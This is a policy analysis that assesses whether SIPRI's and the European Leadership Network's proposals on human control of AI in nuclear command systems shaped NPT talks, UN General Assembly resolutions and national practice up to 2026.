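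According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, a major reason the conference failed was a dispute over a sentence that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it and Iran refused to accept it. AI did not cause the failure, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* mentions it only as one of the mounting threats in the background.

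Russia's position is odd, because it had told the conference in its own report that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. It seems to have objected less to the principle than to a multilateral text on it. Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, has said that Russia took the same position in other bodies before the Lima meeting. More research on the dangers of automation would probably not have changed Russia's vote, because its government already claimed to recognise those dangers.

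In 2020 SIPRI recommended discussing AI in the First Committee because it considered NPT meetings too crowded for a serious discussion. The only UN resolution on nuclear command later passed in the First Committee, but Mexico did not need SIPRI's advice to choose that forum. Governments normally take disarmament proposals there, and a majority can adopt a text that a single state could block at the NPT conference.

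### The Geneva exchange and the 2026 session

The meeting that resolution 80/58 requested took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that government and academic experts briefed the participants, mostly on conventional uses such as targeting software. The United States did not attend. Many participants said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and some warned about escalation if AI entered nuclear command. Russia firmly opposed any binding measures, and participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful.

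This was the best opportunity so far for outside researchers to address UN members on military AI. Klare does not name the experts who spoke, so researchers from SIPRI or the ELN may have been among them. Even if they were, participants who repeated the phrase "humans, not machines" could have taken it from the Secretary-General, who had been using it for a year.

A month later Kimball called the exchange inconclusive. In the same speech he proposed that nuclear-armed states report regularly on their use of AI to a standing group of government experts, an idea he credited in part to resolution 80/23. He also cited Oliver Meier's ELN commentary on private companies. This is a rare documented case of someone using the ELN's work in a disarmament proposal, but Kimball runs an advocacy group and cited the commentary on a point other than human control.

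By the autumn UNIDIR had become more central. Over the summer it had set up a permanent center on AI, peace and security, and UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that all five NPT nuclear powers had helped to fund the center (ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026)). Neither SIPRI nor the ELN is known to have had support from all five powers for work on this subject. The funding gives UNIDIR access to Russia and the United States, which both oppose the Assembly's resolutions. In October UNIDIR also announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers.

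The First Committee met in October and November 2026. The Assembly had put AI in nuclear command on the session's provisional agenda in resolution 80/23, and South Korea's ambassador had asked states in Geneva to bring ideas for follow-up. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* appears to describe a vote from this session, but autonomous weapons are a separate agenda item. There is no clear public account yet of a new vote on nuclear command. If Mexico did reintroduce its text, the changes since 2025 would be a fairer test of the two institutes' influence than the original, because both had published detailed proposals that the sponsors could use by the 2026 session.

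## Did states adopt anything the institutes asked for beyond the basic pledge?

SIPRI and the ELN asked for much more than the basic pledge, but no government is known to have adopted any of their more distinctive proposals on their advice. The closest match is in resolution 80/23, where the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to adopt policies "operationalizing" human control. SIPRI had asked for something similar, but the resolution's sponsors left out most of what made SIPRI's proposal distinctive.

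Nearly everyone who studied the subject recommended the basic pledge, so an unusual proposal would be easier to trace to one adviser. But how much a refusal shows about the institutes' reach depends on the proposal. A nuclear-armed state might have to give up a military advantage under a moratorium, so officials might reject it even if they had read the study and found it persuasive. They would give up much less by agreeing on a definition, and if governments ignored that too, the institutes probably had little reach.

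### What SIPRI added in 2025

In March, Su and colleagues reviewed what governments had already agreed on military AI and asked how much of it could apply to nuclear forces. They suggested that all nine nuclear-armed states first commit to human control, then identify the systems in which advanced AI worried them most and agree on red lines for how far and in what form AI could enter those systems. They chose this structure because AI changes quickly, so a limit based on a model's technical features could soon be out of date, and because a rule written for command systems might not suit warning satellites or missiles.

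Su and colleagues also wanted like-minded states to develop common standards for testing military AI, including simulated attacks on it. They did not expect rapid progress, partly because they saw the same problem with inspections as SIPRI had in 2020. They thought any multilateral rule in the near future would have to leave nuclear strategies and forces largely as they were. The basic pledge does so, but strict red lines might require states to change them.

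SIPRI's next paper, in June, was about AI outside nuclear systems, which the pledges do not cover. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. If an enemy used AI to mount a cyberattack on one during a conventional war, the United States might think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. Software that advises commanders is another concern, because it may predict where a ballistic missile will land quite well but be much worse at predicting what an enemy intends. SIPRI recommended several layers of human authorization before any nuclear use, training standards for operators, and checks against more than one source of information.

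The October report, *Pragmatic Approaches*, contains the longest list of proposals. SIPRI asked states to clarify what they mean by human control and to publish national declarations on their use of AI in nuclear forces, which the UN Security Council might endorse. It suggested hotlines for incidents involving AI, and wanted any future failsafe review to cover failures of AI models. It also proposed an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to include conventional weapons that can carry nuclear warheads, because a state could otherwise avoid it by calling a system conventional.

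One of the more original ideas in the October report was to regulate behaviour instead of software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. Similar rules could cover underwater drones that track nuclear-armed submarines. Other navies could see whether a drone kept its distance without inspecting its code.

### The ELN's advice to the EU

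The ELN's first publication of 2025 on the subject made recommendations to the EU, which has no nuclear weapons. Alice Saltini wrote *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) with EU funding for a seminar of the EU's network of non-proliferation think tanks, and the ELN republished it in February. The paper recommended that the EU lead discussion of AI and nuclear weapons at the REAIM summits, perhaps after setting up a task force. It also recommended that the EU submit a working paper on AI to the NPT's review meetings and fund research on which uses of AI are too dangerous.

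That research would set thresholds based on the principle that a failure of AI must never lead to catastrophe. Researchers would consider the model's weaknesses, its role in or near nuclear command, and how much human control and backup it had. Saltini had used similar factors in her 2023 framework, but this time she did not ask for a moratorium. She supported the request for research by quoting General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who had already called in October 2024 for studies of how AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly.

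It is unclear whether the EU itself acted on any of this advice. The closest match came from the Stockholm Initiative, a group that includes several EU members, among them Germany and Sweden. On 25 April 2025 it submitted a working paper on emerging technologies to the NPT's preparatory committee. Saltini had suggested a paper for that meeting about two months earlier.

Germany did not need the suggestion to act, although the timing suggests influence. Saltini notes that it had already hosted two side events at the 2024 preparatory committee on how technology affects nuclear decisions, one about AI and the other about emerging technologies more broadly. Austria and other states had also warned of "error and fast-tracked escalation" in an NPT working paper of July 2023, before Saltini's main study came out.

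There is clearer evidence of borrowing in the other direction, with SIPRI taking wording from governments. The Stockholm Initiative's paper lists "design flaws, unintended consequences, including from data, algorithmic and other biases" among the risks of AI. Two months later, SIPRI used nearly the same words in its June paper and cited the Initiative as the source.

### Digital twins and the Rome Declaration

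In April 2025 Pogrebna and colleagues proposed that nuclear-armed states rehearse crises with "digital twins", virtual models that operators keep updating with real data. Leaders could replay the Soviet false alarm of 1983, change a single detail and see whether the outcome would have changed. Experts had tested an early prototype over the previous five months. Pogrebna and colleagues accepted that a government might use the same tool to plan a nuclear war, so they wanted the five NPT powers to discuss responsible use first.

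They also asked the NPT's members to create a working group on digital twins, with co-chairs from one nuclear-weapon state and one non-nuclear-weapon state. The 2026 review conference, which could have set up the group, ended without an agreed outcome. No nuclear-armed state has said it uses the ELN's model. This proposal is distinctive enough that if a government adopted it, that would be strong evidence of influence.

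The European Leadership Network returned to the subject of human control in July 2026, after an assembly of Nobel laureates and others in Rome called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. In *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin argued that governments should take smaller steps while any treaty was under negotiation. He noted that Biden and Xi had not defined how their commitment should work in practice. At a minimum, he wrote, leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question it, and have the time and authority to ignore it.

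This definition of human control is useful because it gives conditions that a government could check. A president who received an AI-generated warning without knowing its source would fail the first condition even if he or she made the final decision. The commentary also suggests that governments had not adopted the network's ideas, since Gryazin still treated failsafe reviews, hotlines for AI incidents and a common P5 agenda on human control as things for governments to do. An ELN author would have had good reason to mention it if a government had taken up one of them.

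### The proposals and state practice

The table compares seven proposals with the closest known practice. The comparison is most reliable up to the end of 2025. For 2026, it relies mainly on the nuclear powers' national reports and on assessments from July, so it could miss a measure that governments agreed to at the REAIM summit in A Coruña or later in the year.

| Proposal | Who asked, and when | Closest state practice | Match |
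|---|---|---|---|
| Keep early warning separate from launch systems | SIPRI, 2020 | Older rules that only a leader can authorize a launch | Partial, and older than the advice |
| Use several independent sensors or algorithms | SIPRI, 2020 and June 2025 | Older American practice of checking one type of sensor against another | Partial, and older than the advice |
| Require testing of AI | SIPRI, March 2025 | US-led declaration of 2023 and Seoul Blueprint of 2024, for military AI in general | Governments acted first |
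| Ban fully automated command or autonomous nuclear weapons | SIPRI, 2020 and October 2025 | US policy in section 1638; a request in resolution 80/23 | Partial; no international ban |
| Halt high-risk models in sensitive parts of NC3 | Saltini, 2023 | None known | None |
| Agree on what human control means | SIPRI, October 2025 | Resolution 80/23 calls for "common understandings" | States have asked for this but not achieved it |
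| Set red lines for AI integration | SIPRI, March 2025 | The July 2022 formula on "critical" actions | No newer or more precise limit known |

The first two rows are weak tests of the institutes' influence. In a country where only the president can order a launch, a person already stands between the warning system and the weapons. American officers were also comparing satellite and radar data long before SIPRI wrote about AI. SIPRI's more unusual safeguard is to use two algorithms trained on different data, but no government has said it does this for nuclear warning.

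SIPRI's proposal on testing builds on a promise governments had already made. In the declaration that the United States launched in November 2023, states promised to test and monitor military AI throughout its life, and 58 states had endorsed the declaration a year later. Su and colleagues cite that promise and propose stricter standards for systems that affect nuclear decisions. A government that published such standards would match what SIPRI asked for.

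The United States has come closest to a legal limit on automation. In spring 2023 members of Congress introduced bills to stop the government from spending money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Congress later passed only the milder policy statement in section 1638. SIPRI had raised the idea of a legal ban three years before the bills. But the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop just six months before them, and that promise is a more likely source of the bills, since legislators could have wanted to put it into law.

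Russia may be moving away from such a ban. It is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once its crew deploys it. If those reports are accurate, Russia would have to give up the weapon or change its design to comply with SIPRI's October 2025 proposal.

American practice also seems to be moving away from Saltini's proposed moratorium. She quotes Cotton as saying that the military was considering "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for modernizing nuclear command, although he wanted to keep a human in the loop. His successor told Congress in March 2026 that AI was already integral to the command's work. These statements don't suggest a halt, though they also don't show that the most sensitive systems use high-risk models.

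Governments have made some progress on defining human control over non-nuclear weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 most states in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The chair had introduced the phrase to bridge disagreements over how much control the law requires. India and Israel had reservations, and states still disagreed about whether the law already requires such control. SIPRI wanted governments to specify which parts of a nuclear decision a person must control, and the phrase does not do that.

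States have found it even harder to agree on red lines. The United States had raised the use of AI in nuclear command with the other four NPT nuclear powers by July 2024, but Su and colleagues write that Russia was reportedly reluctant to negotiate even a shared commitment to human control. The five had therefore stalled on the first stage of SIPRI's plan before SIPRI published it.

Some states without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. Confidential sources in the US government told Saltini that states in the Global South and parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons feared the nuclear clause in the American declaration might make the weapons seem legitimate. Detailed standards for AI in nuclear command would probably meet the same objection, however good the research behind them.

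### The call to put human control into operation

In the second paragraph of resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control of command systems that use AI. Affirming human control would only repeat the basic pledge, but operationalizing it would require states to decide details such as who checks a warning and how that person can overrule the software.

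SIPRI had identified this gap. In March 2025 Su and colleagues wrote that it "remains to be seen" how the United States and China would operationalize the Biden–Xi commitment. In October SIPRI wrote that states needed to clarify how human oversight would work across different nuclear functions. The March paper came out early enough to influence the resolution, but the October report may not have. The draft resolution is dated 16 October 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), and SIPRI gives only the month for its report. But SIPRI thanks "many experts and officials" for taking part in the project, so diplomats could have heard its argument earlier.

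The word "operationalizing" does not identify a source, because diplomats had been using similar language in the talks on autonomous weapons. Palestine, for example, submitted a proposal there for a "normative and operational framework" in March 2023. In September 2024 the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, published a commentary by Brianna Rosen on moving from principles to action in governing military AI. Anyone who compared the existing pledges could also have seen that they lacked detail.

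The resolution also leaves out most of SIPRI's detail. It does not list the actions that people must control, call for testing standards or mention failsafe reviews. Its one specific limit is on AI starting nuclear use by itself. SIPRI had asked for a similar limit in 2020, and many others had recommended it since.

To compare these two points, suppose for illustration that we assign starting odds of 1:4 that SIPRI influenced the clause. Suppose also that the sponsors would have used "operationalizing" or a similar word with probability 0.6 if SIPRI influenced them and 0.4 if it did not, and that they would have left out SIPRI's details with probability 0.5 if it influenced them, perhaps to win votes, and 0.8 if it did not.

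1/4 × 0.6/0.4 × 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.23, or about 1:4.3

The similar wording raises the chance of influence about as much as the missing detail lowers it, so the estimate stays at about 19%. If one of Mexico's earlier drafts contained a list of nuclear functions like SIPRI's, and the sponsors removed it during consultations, the missing detail would no longer count against influence.

### Slow or secret adoption

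The institutes may still have had effects that the public texts do not show. SIPRI published its most detailed proposals only fourteen months before December 2026, and governments often take years to change how they run nuclear forces. Bruun and colleagues found that many of the 2025 talks on AI and security were still about terms and concerns, so governments may not yet have needed detailed proposals.

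States may also have adopted some recommendations in secret. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command in February 2025, the Ministry of Defence replied that research to "identify, understand, and mitigate" the risks of AI in sensitive uses was under way. The researchers could be using Saltini's framework or SIPRI's work on training data, and the ministry would have no reason to announce it. They could just as well be using methods from the ministry's own laboratories.

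Secrecy explains the lack of evidence better for some proposals than for others. A government can train two warning algorithms on different data without telling anyone, and the safeguard will still work. A shared definition or an agreed red line works only if other governments know about it. A few governments could agree on one privately, but an agreement among many would be hard to hide. The lack of any known agreement on definitions or red lines is therefore better evidence against the institutes' influence than the lack of public evidence about algorithms.

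The institutes may also have changed how officials understand the pledge without changing its text. By 2025 many governments were discussing more than the moment of launch. In resolution 80/23, the Assembly worried about "induced distortions in decision-making environments". This is close to SIPRI's argument in June that AI can undermine human judgement even when a person makes the decision. But the three Western nuclear powers had already included the steps that inform a decision in their July 2022 promise, and researchers outside both institutes had made the same argument since at least 2020.

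A government's list of "critical" actions would be clearer evidence of such an effect if it were organized by SIPRI's functions or Saltini's levels of risk.
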